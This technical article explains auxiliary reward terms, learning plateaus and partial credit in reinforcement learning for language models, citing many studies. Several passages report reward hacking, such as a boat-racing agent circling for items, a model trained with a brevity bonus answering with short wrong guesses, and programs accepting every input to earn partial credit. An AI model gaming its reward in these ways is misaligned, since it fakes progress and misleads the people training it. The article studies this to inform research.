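# Auxiliary reward terms in reinforcement learning: plateaus, shaping and reward hacking

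## Main rewards and added terms

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is often too coarse to learn from. For example, a walking robot that scores 1 for crossing the room and 0 for everything else may fall over ten thousand times and score 0 each time. Designers therefore add an auxiliary reward term, such as a little credit for each step forward. However, the program learns to collect this added reward just as readily as the main one.

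### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a woman new to a city has to walk from the station to her office without a map. The *state* is her situation at a given moment, here the corner where she is standing. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing actions, for example turning left at the bakery seven times in ten. Her *main reward* is 1 for reaching the office and 0 for reaching any other corner.

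The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The shorter walk is worth slightly more, even without a penalty on distance.

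A *value function* gives the return the learner can expect from each state if she keeps to her current policy. The value is high at the corner across from the office and near zero at a corner on the far side of the river, at least until her policy improves.

*Policy gradient* methods improve the policy directly. For every action taken, the algorithm works out which small change to the policy would make that action more likely, then moves in that direction in proportion to the return that followed. In symbols, the gradient of the expected return J is

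∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

where E is an average over many walks, the sum runs over the steps of a walk, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking it. Most algorithms subtract a baseline from Q, often the value of the state, and the difference is the *advantage*: how much better the action turned out than usual. If she normally needs 17 steps from the bakery and today's turn got her there in 15, that turn has an advantage of about 0.02.

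### How language models fit in

A language model can take the walker's place. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, and developers nearly always set γ to 1. The return is then the same at every token of a 5,000-token solution, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to filler.

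The grade has two main sources. One is a reward model, a network trained on the preferences of people or another AI system between pairs of responses. The other is an automatic check, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs a program against tests. DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It avoided learned reward models for those tasks because it had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation.

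To turn grades into advantages, the training algorithm needs a baseline. PPO, an older standard method, trains a second network to estimate values, typically one about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, grades each, and takes the group's average as the baseline. For response i in a group of n, the group-relative advantage is

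Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. When the model gets one grade for the whole response, every token in it shares this advantage. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question in the first of these projects and 16 in the second.

For example, suppose a model gives four responses to a maths problem, and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the first response more likely and the others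 less likely.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on a convention. Software that divides the sum of the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n gets a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division by the standard deviation, which here leaves advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. In all three versions, four wrong answers would give four advantages of zero, and a long run of such groups produces a *plateau*, a stretch of training in which the measured reward hardly moves.

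### Adding a second signal

Call the main reward R and the auxiliary term F. With a weight λ that sets how much F counts, the learner trains on

R + λF

In the example with four responses, the designer might also want short answers and set F to 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one, with λ = 0.5. If the right answer is long, two wrong ones are short and the third wrong one is long, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The right answer still has the highest advantage, but the advantages of the two short wrong answers have risen from −0.58 to 0, so training no longer pushes their probability down.

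Real systems often combine several such terms. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained the first version of its reasoning model with an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model also mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a third reward in a later version, equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a system for broad web searches, scores the answer, adds rewards for format and tool use, and subtracts a length penalty, but sets the total reward to zero if the format is invalid. Its tool-use reward requires only that the model open a browser tool at least once, so a single pointless call would earn it.

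It helps to sort these terms by what the designer wants from them.

*Progress towards the goal.* The walker gets a point for each block that brings her closer to the office. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is partial credit for an answer that meets some of the conditions for success. Progress terms can distort the task, but building them with potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

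*Novelty.* This bonus rewards the walker for taking streets she has never walked before. It doesn't indicate whether a new street leads anywhere useful, but is meant to keep her from circling the station forever. Yang and colleagues discuss using such bonuses to steer a language model's sampling towards lines of reasoning it has rarely tried.

*Side properties* include length, format, style and readability. Most of the works in Yang and colleagues' catalogue of added terms for language models target these properties. Unlike with other added terms, the designer wants the property itself, whether or not it helps the model learn, and so may accept some loss of main reward, as DeepSeek did with its language term.

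*Scores for intermediate steps.* For language models, these scores usually come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a reasoning chain. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that an outcome reward is zero at every token but the last, while step scores arrive at the end of each reasoning step. A step score that estimates how much closer the step has brought the solution is also a progress reward.

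### Auxiliary prediction tasks

Auxiliary tasks are a different technique from auxiliary reward terms, despite the confusingly similar name. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing agent called UNREAL, whose network was trained on extra tasks. In one of them, the network predicted from three recent frames of the game whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards were rare in these games, so the researchers chose the training examples so that half contained one. The agent earned no reward for a correct prediction. The task only changed the network's internal representation of the screen, which the policy also used.

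This is like the walker guessing from the look of a street whether the office is around the corner. She gets no reward for guessing, but it makes her better at noticing office buildings. In three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same kind of agent without the side tasks, and it learned about ten times faster.

UNREAL's training formula also contains weights written λ, but they multiply the errors on the side tasks and leave the reward for playing the game unchanged. An added reward changes which behaviour counts as best, whereas a prediction task changes what the network can easily perceive. A side task can still affect where the agent goes. Another UNREAL task trained separate policies to change the pixels on the screen as much as possible, and *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that too large a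 weight on it would bias the shared representation towards flickering parts of the image, which could indirectly draw the agent to random, noisy places.

Where a term sits in the code also doesn't determine whether it changes what training favours. Training for language models often includes a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the standard PPO recipe subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. In both places the penalty applies to the policy's own choices, so it changes what training favours.

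### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while doing worse, or no better, on the true objective, which is what the designers want. Yang and colleagues retell the classic case of a boat-racing game. The agent received reward for winning the race and also for collecting items along the way, which acted as an auxiliary term. It ended up circling in a small area and collecting the same items repeatedly, because this earned more reward than racing, and it never completed the race.

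Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the two rewards rank them in opposite order. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A reward that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is harmless, since no two cleaning plans exist that it ranks against the owner's wishes. A reward for the attic alone is hackable. It favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms, when the owner would rather have the two.

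Unhackable pairs of rewards are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose actions at random, in any proportions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Taken literally, this means almost every auxiliary term worth adding makes the reward hackable. But a pair counts as hackable if hacking is possible anywhere among all policies, and training visits only some of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by its result, which is that the policy optimised for the stand-in reward earns less true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. This standard is easier to apply to a real training run, but it is more lenient, since a policy that only matches the base policy after a great deal of training would pass.

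An added term makes this harder to track because there are now three quantities: the true objective, the main reward R that measures it imperfectly, and the added term F. The sum R + λF can rise while R falls. R and F can also both rise while performance on the true objective gets worse, if the automatic check or reward model behind R has exploitable flaws. Yang and colleagues argue that every added component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to do so. They also acknowledge that sparse rewards give the learner little to go on.

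The maths experiments of Li and colleagues show that a reasonable added term can quickly override the main reward. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on correctness plus a brevity reward, given for any response under 200 tokens, it answered 1, in 8 tokens. Neither reward was faulty, but a bare guess always receives the brevity reward, while a worked solution receives the correctness reward only if it succeeds. Lowering the weight on the brevity reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed at another.

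The same brevity reward did much less damage when it counted only for correct answers. When it was simply added to the correctness reward, the larger Qwen3-4B got at least one right answer in four attempts on 22.0% of problems. When only correct answers could earn it, the figure was 58.1%, and responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. How a term enters the reward can therefore matter as much as the term itself. But shortening answers is a modest job for an auxiliary term, and this model could already find some right ones. A learner that never answers correctly would never receive the conditional reward, so it needs a different kind of added signal. It remains to be shown whether a term can make learning easier in that case without the learner pursuing the term for its own sake.

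## Why learning stalls where rewards do not differ

Policy gradient methods learn from differences between rewards. The update is zero when everything a learner tries earns the same reward, and close to zero when success is rare. A learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can need more than nine times as long to become competent as one that succeeds once in a hundred.

### A policy with one adjustable number

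Suppose a policy can produce only two outputs, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. A single parameter θ, called a logit, sets the probability of the correct output:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two outputs are equally likely. At θ = −4.6, p is 0.01, and at θ = −6.9 it is 0.001.

The expected reward is p, so its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The policy gradient formula gives the same result. The correct output appears with probability p and then contributes 1 − p to the gradient, while the wrong output has reward 0 and contributes nothing. The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01, because the correct output rarely appears.

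Now let training follow the exact gradient in continuous time, so that θ rises at the rate p(1 − p). Since p changes with θ at that same rate, p rises over time at the rate p²(1 − p)². The time needed to get from a starting value p₀ to 0.5 is therefore

T = ∫ dp / (p²(1 − p)²), from p₀ to 0.5

 = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

From p₀ = 0.01, the time is 100 − 1.01 + 9.19, or about 108 units. From p₀ = 0.001, it is 1,000 − 1.00 + 13.81, or about 1,013 units. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step covers a tenth of a unit, so these times are roughly 1,080 and 10,130 steps. The second case takes about nine times as long, although θ starts only one and a half times as far from 0.

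Most of the time passes while p is very low. Of the 108 units of time, 51 pass as p rises from 1% to 2%, and only 13 as it rises from 10% to 50%. A graph of reward against time therefore looks like a flat line followed by a sudden rise, even though the learning rule never changes.

The gradient is just as small at p = 0.99, but there the policy has almost nothing left to gain, so a small gradient is a problem only when the reward is low.

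The expression p(1 − p) is also the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so in this small example the gradient that training follows equals the reward variance.

### Groups in which every response scores the same

An exact gradient is a generous assumption. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from samples, and on a plateau most samples carry no information. If the G responses in a GRPO group are independent and each is right with probability p, they are all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a tied group, in which every advantage is zero, is

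p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that a response is right | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With eight responses per prompt and a success probability of p = 0.01, only about one group in 13 contains different rewards for the model to learn from. Larger groups help, but each extra response takes more compute, and at p = 0.001 nearly all groups still have identical rewards even with 64 responses.

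A model with p = 0.99 also has 92% of its groups tied at G = 8, but in nearly all of those ties every answer is right. The total share of ties in a training log is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is stuck or has finished learning. Ties in which every answer is wrong are more worrying, because they come from the prompts where the model has the most to learn.

When a rare success does appear, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it more weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) derives an advantage of √(wrong/right) for each correct response under right-or-wrong rewards, where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right responses in the group. A lone correct answer among 16 gets √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group.

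This shortens the plateau without removing it. With very large groups, the slope in the one-logit example becomes √(p(1 − p)), which at p = 0.01 is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. The climb to 0.5 then takes about 20 units from p = 0.01 and 63 from p = 0.001. The drawback is that this also boosts lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues point out that a model picking at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time.

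### Tied groups in real training runs

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted tied groups while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each group held four responses to one prompt. Of the 800 groups they logged, 54.75% had all four answers wrong and 14.5% had all four right, so 69.25% were tied. The counts come from a single training run.

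This is more than double the 32% that the formula gives for a model with 25% accuracy. The formula applies to a single prompt, and accuracy varies between prompts. If a model always solved half of its prompts and never solved the other half, its average accuracy would be 50%, but every group would be tied. Nie and colleagues prove that variation between prompts can only raise the share of ties above what the formula gives for their average accuracy.

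They estimate that 90% of groups of two are tied, but this may be too high. They report a success rate of zero on 57.5% of prompts, a success rate of one on 22.5%, and an average of 32.5%. These figures match exactly if the remaining 20% of prompts had a success rate of one half, as they would if each rate was estimated from two samples. In that case, 80% of the observed groups would be tied.

Their remedy changes the reference point and adds no reward. Instead of subtracting the group's average, they set the advantage to

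A = 2r − 1

so that a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one always gets −1. In an all-wrong group, training now makes all four responses less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other responses, some of which are correct.

After 200 training steps with groups of four, the usual group-average method averaged 28.4% on the GSM8K test over seven runs, hardly above the untrained model's 25.5%. The fixed reference point averaged 73.8% over seven runs, and its worst run (64.6%) scored higher than the best run without it (30.6%). With groups of eight, where ties are rarer, the group average reached 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%.

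It is less clear why the difference at four was so large. Averaged over many samples, both rules push the model in the same direction on any prompt. At 25% accuracy, Nie and colleagues calculate an average push of 2.0 for the fixed reference and 1.43 for the group average. They argue that the important thing is to get some signal from tied groups, and point to another variant that reached 45.9% with an average push of only 1.02.

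The testing conditions may explain part of the fixed reference's advantage. The untrained model's 25.5% came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. When the researchers instead sampled answers to 200 of the questions, allowing up to 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 81.4%, the group-average model 85.3% and the fixed-reference model 93.2%. The gap between the two trained models was then 8 points instead of 45. Training had capped responses at 256 tokens, so some of the larger gap could reflect learning to finish in time or to present the answer in the required form. The advantage also did not carry over to MATH-500, a harder test. With groups of eight, the fixed reference averaged 29.3% over three runs and the group average 32.3%.

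A fixed reference point can't help a model that never succeeds, either. When every answer in a group is wrong, the average update is still proportional to the gradient of p, the probability of a correct answer, and that gradient vanishes as p approaches zero. Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.4% both before and after training with the fixed reference. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the large share of prompts on which the model almost never produced a correct answer.

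*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar waste of samples in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where more than 35% of prompts produced no correct response and so no learning signal. The paper also compares two versions of GRPO at successive points in training. The version with more all-wrong prompts tended to have the lower test score, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that ties cause poor performance, because a weaker model will also fail on more prompts.

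The AERO method concentrates samples on prompts where they are most likely to break a tie in rewards. It begins with eight responses per prompt, then generates two more at a time for all-wrong prompts until a correct one appears or it reaches the shared sampling limit. If a tie remains, AERO replaces the observed success rate c/n, where c of n responses are correct, with (c + 1)/(n + 2). Eight failures then give an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0, which puts each wrong response slightly below the reference point. Zhang and colleagues report that AERO uses about 48% less computing than GRPO, with equal or better test scores.

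### Reward variance limits the speed of learning

Most rewards are not simply right or wrong, and a language model has far more than two possible outputs. The slope then no longer equals the reward variance, but the variance still limits how steep it can be. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single prompt the size of the expected gradient is at most

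6 · L · J · Var^(1/3)

Here L is the length of the output, and J measures how strongly the network's next-token scores respond to a change in its parameters. Var is the variance of the reward over the responses the current model is likely to give. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt on which every likely response is equally mediocre is as flat as one the model has mastered.

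Razin and colleagues found many prompts whose outputs earn nearly the same reward in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models by reinforcement learning. Adam, the usual optimisation method, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so these prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty, but it requires someone to supply good outputs for the model to imitate. In the one-logit example, its gradient is 1 − p, which is largest when the policy is worst. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 5.6 time units instead of 108. On some GRUE datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on as few as 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

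A small gradient at the start doesn't yet prove that learning will be slow, because the slope might steepen quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out. They proved that the time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C · Var₀^(−1/3)

where Var₀ is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. The factor C depends on the size of the gain, the output length, J and the weight of any penalty for drifting from the original model. The bound applies to gains in the reward used for training and also to gains on the true objective. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

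The actual time can be much longer than this lower bound. In the one-logit example, lowering the initial p from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the variance about tenfold. This slightly more than doubles the bound, but the actual time grows by a factor of nine.

The proof first bounds the gradient at a single moment in training. A response counts as an outlier if its reward lies more than a distance c from the average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of outliers to Var/c². Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, outliers add at most 4LJ · Var/c² to the gradient. A constant reward produces no gradient, because no change to the policy can make every response more likely at once. Only deviations from the average therefore affect the gradient. For the remaining responses these deviations are at most c, so those responses add at most 2LJc. Setting c = Var^(1/3) makes the two amounts 4LJ · Var^(1/3)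 and 2LJ · Var^(1/3), which add up to the 2023 bound.

The rest of the proof by Razin and colleagues bounds how fast the variance can grow. Its growth rate is at most a constant times Var^(4/3), so a variance that starts at a low value Var₀ needs a time of order Var₀^(−1/3) to grow substantially. Until then, the model's parameters barely move, and no expected reward can change much.

This result assumes exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate. It covers any network that turns scores into next-token probabilities in the standard way. J could in principle grow during training and weaken the bound, but the experiments showed no sign that any such growth made up for low variance.

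The bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. A reward model that gives 0.51 to every good response and 0.50 to every bad one makes no ranking errors, but the variance of its rewards is at most 0.000025.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair is fast, provided it scores one good response far above all others. This comparison assumes a *tabular* policy, in which each output has its own logit. Real language models share parameters between outputs, so changing one output's logit also changes others, and the comparison is less certain to hold for them than the general bound.

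They tested the idea by training Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true objective. They trained five weaker reward models on its judgements and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, the squeezed version had a variance of 0.111, while the five weaker models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The squeezed version had perfect accuracy, but the weaker models ranked only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own response pairs correctly.

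The squeezed version raised the true objective considerably more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores, whose variance was 0.256. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the true objective levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell when the policy began to exploit their errors.

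After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true objective. Accuracy on Pythia's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the true gain, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with it, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy is harmful in general.

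A further experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model depended on the language model, because a reward model can give different scores to one language model's likely outputs and equal scores to another's. RM-Gemma-2B's rewards had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true objective did not improve correspondingly.

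The same trade-off applies to an auxiliary reward term. Where the main reward R is flat, nearly all the variance in R + λF comes from F. The added term can give training a gradient to follow, but that gradient favors higher F, which may not increase R. Multiplying the existing rewards by a constant is no substitute, because it increases the variance but amplifies the sampling noise just as much. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the pattern of results.

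### Plateaus and jumps when tasks differ in length

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, and the reward on the hard ones may stay flat for a long time and then jump. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to gaps in difficulty between the problems.

In their task, a model receives a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in order. It earns 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The model already knows how to carry out any single operation, but it has to learn which item on the list comes next. Let Δ be the probability it gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Apart from a small chance of guessing, the expected reward is about Δ^L, and the gradient is proportional to

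Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

This resembles p(1 − p), with p replaced by Δ^L, the chance of getting a whole chain right. When Δ is 0.9, Δ^L is 0.59 for a chain of five steps and 0.009 for a chain of 45. Δ is far lower in an untrained model, and the gradient on long tasks shrinks exponentially with their length.

When the training set mixes lengths, the short tasks provide the first usable gradient. They teach the model to find the right item on the list, which long tasks also require. As the model masters the short tasks, 1 − Δ shrinks, and so does the gradient from them. If the next length is only moderately longer, the model starts to earn reward on it before that gradient fades, and keeps improving. Intermediate lengths can therefore sustain learning across tasks, as partial credit can within a single task.

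If the next tasks are much longer, the model has to rely on the weak gradient still available from the short tasks to keep improving. Its reward on the long tasks hardly changes at first, then rises quickly because small gains at each step compound over the chain. Raising the per-step success rate Δ from 0.90 to 0.98 lifts success on a 45-step task from about 1% to 40%.

Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from when the model reaches 99% success on one length to when it reaches 1% on the next. They prove that plateaus are much shorter when the ratio between successive lengths is constant than when it grows with the number of possible states.

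The proof relies on strong assumptions. Training follows expected gradients, with no sampling noise, and the model is a one-layer transformer whose skill at single operations never changes. At the start, it attends equally to every item on the list. Applying the operations in the wrong order must almost never give the right final state, and the results hold in the limit of very many states.

In a small simulation with 96 states by Huang and colleagues, progress at each length carried over to the next when the mixture contained lengths 5, 15 and 45. With only lengths 5 and 35, success at 35 stayed near zero, even though 35 is shorter than 45. For convenience, the simulation used operations whose order makes no difference. This departs from their own assumption, but they argue that it matters little at these lengths.

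They also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, it passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. In mixtures with closely spaced lengths, accuracy on the harder problems rose sharply, one length after another. In mixtures with wide gaps, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at the zero plateau without a later jump.

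For the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the widely spaced mixture went up to 18 digits and the closely spaced one only to 10, so the difficulty of the longest problems may explain part of the difference. Both of the smaller model's mixtures ran from three to nine digits, so comparing them is fairer.

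## Partial credit as a way off a plateau

With partial credit, a program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.7 instead of 0, so the failed programs in a group can get different scores. In one experiment, this helped a language model go from no correct answers to nearly all correct, but only after the researchers removed the partial credit. In another, a model trained with partial credit learned half of the task, while a model trained without it learned the whole task.

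### Credit for passing some of the tests

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a language model on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010. In the game, robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory, and the player builds a machine that accepts some robots and rejects others. The researchers turned the game into a tiny programming language and wrote their own puzzles for it, so neither had appeared in the model's earlier training. One kind of instruction removes the first colour from the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. In the puzzle family HAS, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest.

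Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no working program for these puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 742 of them, sampling 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles at every step. With a pass/fail reward, the reward stayed at zero. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.

A staged scheme worked. The researchers used the share of tests passed as the reward during a warm-up, then switched to pass/fail. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then jumped and ended near 100%. In terms of R + λF, they trained on F alone and then on R alone, never on the sum.

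A reward for the share of tests passed could level off. A program that sends every robot straight to the exit accepts every tape, so if half of the test tapes contain the pattern, it scores 0.5 without reading any of them. Improving on that score may require a completely different program. A model that converges on such programs is hacking its reward, since it solves no more puzzles than before.

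The warm-up is still useful because pass/fail reward needs only a few successes to start working. Each training step produces 768 programs. At a full-pass rate of 0.01%, a program passes every test about once every 13 steps. At 0.5%, about four programs do so per step, usually in different groups, and each breaks a tie in its group's rewards. After the switch to pass/fail reward, a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns no more than one that passes none, so training no longer favours it.

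Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long flat stretch, and attribute it to the model discovering the key strategy. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for this, since the policy with one adjustable number produced the same shape without discovering anything. The rise from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly 100% is much better evidence that the model learned to do something new. A jump can also happen without partial credit. With only pass/fail reward, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, a task where it already solved some basic cases. Its success rate stayed near zero for about 200 steps and then jumped to 70%.

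The researchers also tried to shorten the plateau in Manufactoria. They saved successful programs and put up to three of them back into the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

With the warm-up, the share of tests passed on PREPEND, a harder family, rose modestly and then levelled off, but the full-pass rate stayed at zero. A short warm-up also made training faster and smoother when the model had a small chance of success from the start.

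### Step scores that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several methods that should help when success is rare, and found that none helped when the model never succeeded. Given a list of the connections between nodes in a star-shaped graph, the model had to give the route from the centre to the tip of one branch. With ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct route.

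Their baseline was Dr. GRPO with a reward for correct routes only. They compared it with three more elaborate methods:

- *VinePPO* gives each reasoning step its own advantage, so that a decisive step counts for more than filler.
- *Progress rewards* combine a score for each step with the reward for the final answer. A separate model, the prover, supplies the step scores by trying to finish the solution.
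- *Best-of-N-aware training* aims for at least one correct answer among N attempts, which should encourage the model to vary its answers.

All four methods stayed at zero success, even though the researchers trained the two that used step scores for about five times as long as the others.

VinePPO's step scores depend on eventual success, even though they look like dense rewards. To score a step, VinePPO has the model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The score is the change in the success rate. If every attempt fails, the score is 0 − 0 = 0, however sensible the step was. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, then with three attempts before and three after, more than 99% of steps would score zero.

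Unlike step scores derived from eventual success, the share of tests passed in Manufactoria can differ between two failed programs. A comparable reward for the graph task might be the number of correct nodes in the route. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward, so their result applies to step scores derived from eventual success and does not show whether simple partial credit would have worked.

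A stronger prover can make the step scores non-zero. Prakash and Buvanesh tried one that solved about 65% of the hard graphs and another that solved about 85%. Roughly 50% and 60% of the step scores were non-zero with these provers, respectively, but the trained model still never succeeded, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model in training. A step from which a prover can finish may not help a model that cannot follow the prover's method. Some of the non-zero scores may also have been noise, because success rates estimated from a few attempts will often differ before and after a useless step.

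Best-of-N-aware training failed in another way. It weights failed responses more heavily as the chance of failure approaches 1, so the updates lowered the probability of the model's own outputs so strongly that it began repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

The researchers had to write their own versions of several methods, so faulty code could have affected the results. To check for this, they repeated the comparison on graphs with three branches of length three, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. All four methods learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO. The methods can evidently speed up learning once some attempts succeed, but the study covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

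### Easier tasks in place of added reward

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the hard graphs by changing the training data. They mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five and trained with plain Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct routes. The resulting model reached about 85% on the hard graphs, and even one trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65%. Easier tasks have an advantage over partial credit here because wrong answers never earn reward.

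Other easy graphs did not help. When the researchers mixed in graphs with two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When they used five branches of length two, the model looked up the answer in the list of connections, so it had no need to follow a branch to its end and go back if the tip was wrong. In both cases the average training reward stopped at about 0.5, because the model had learned to solve the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

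A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, with the training reward approaching 1. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including tasks of every available difficulty instead of guessing which ones will help. They attribute the success to easier tasks teaching reusable skills, such as backtracking, since searching among a few skills is much easier than searching among all possible token sequences.

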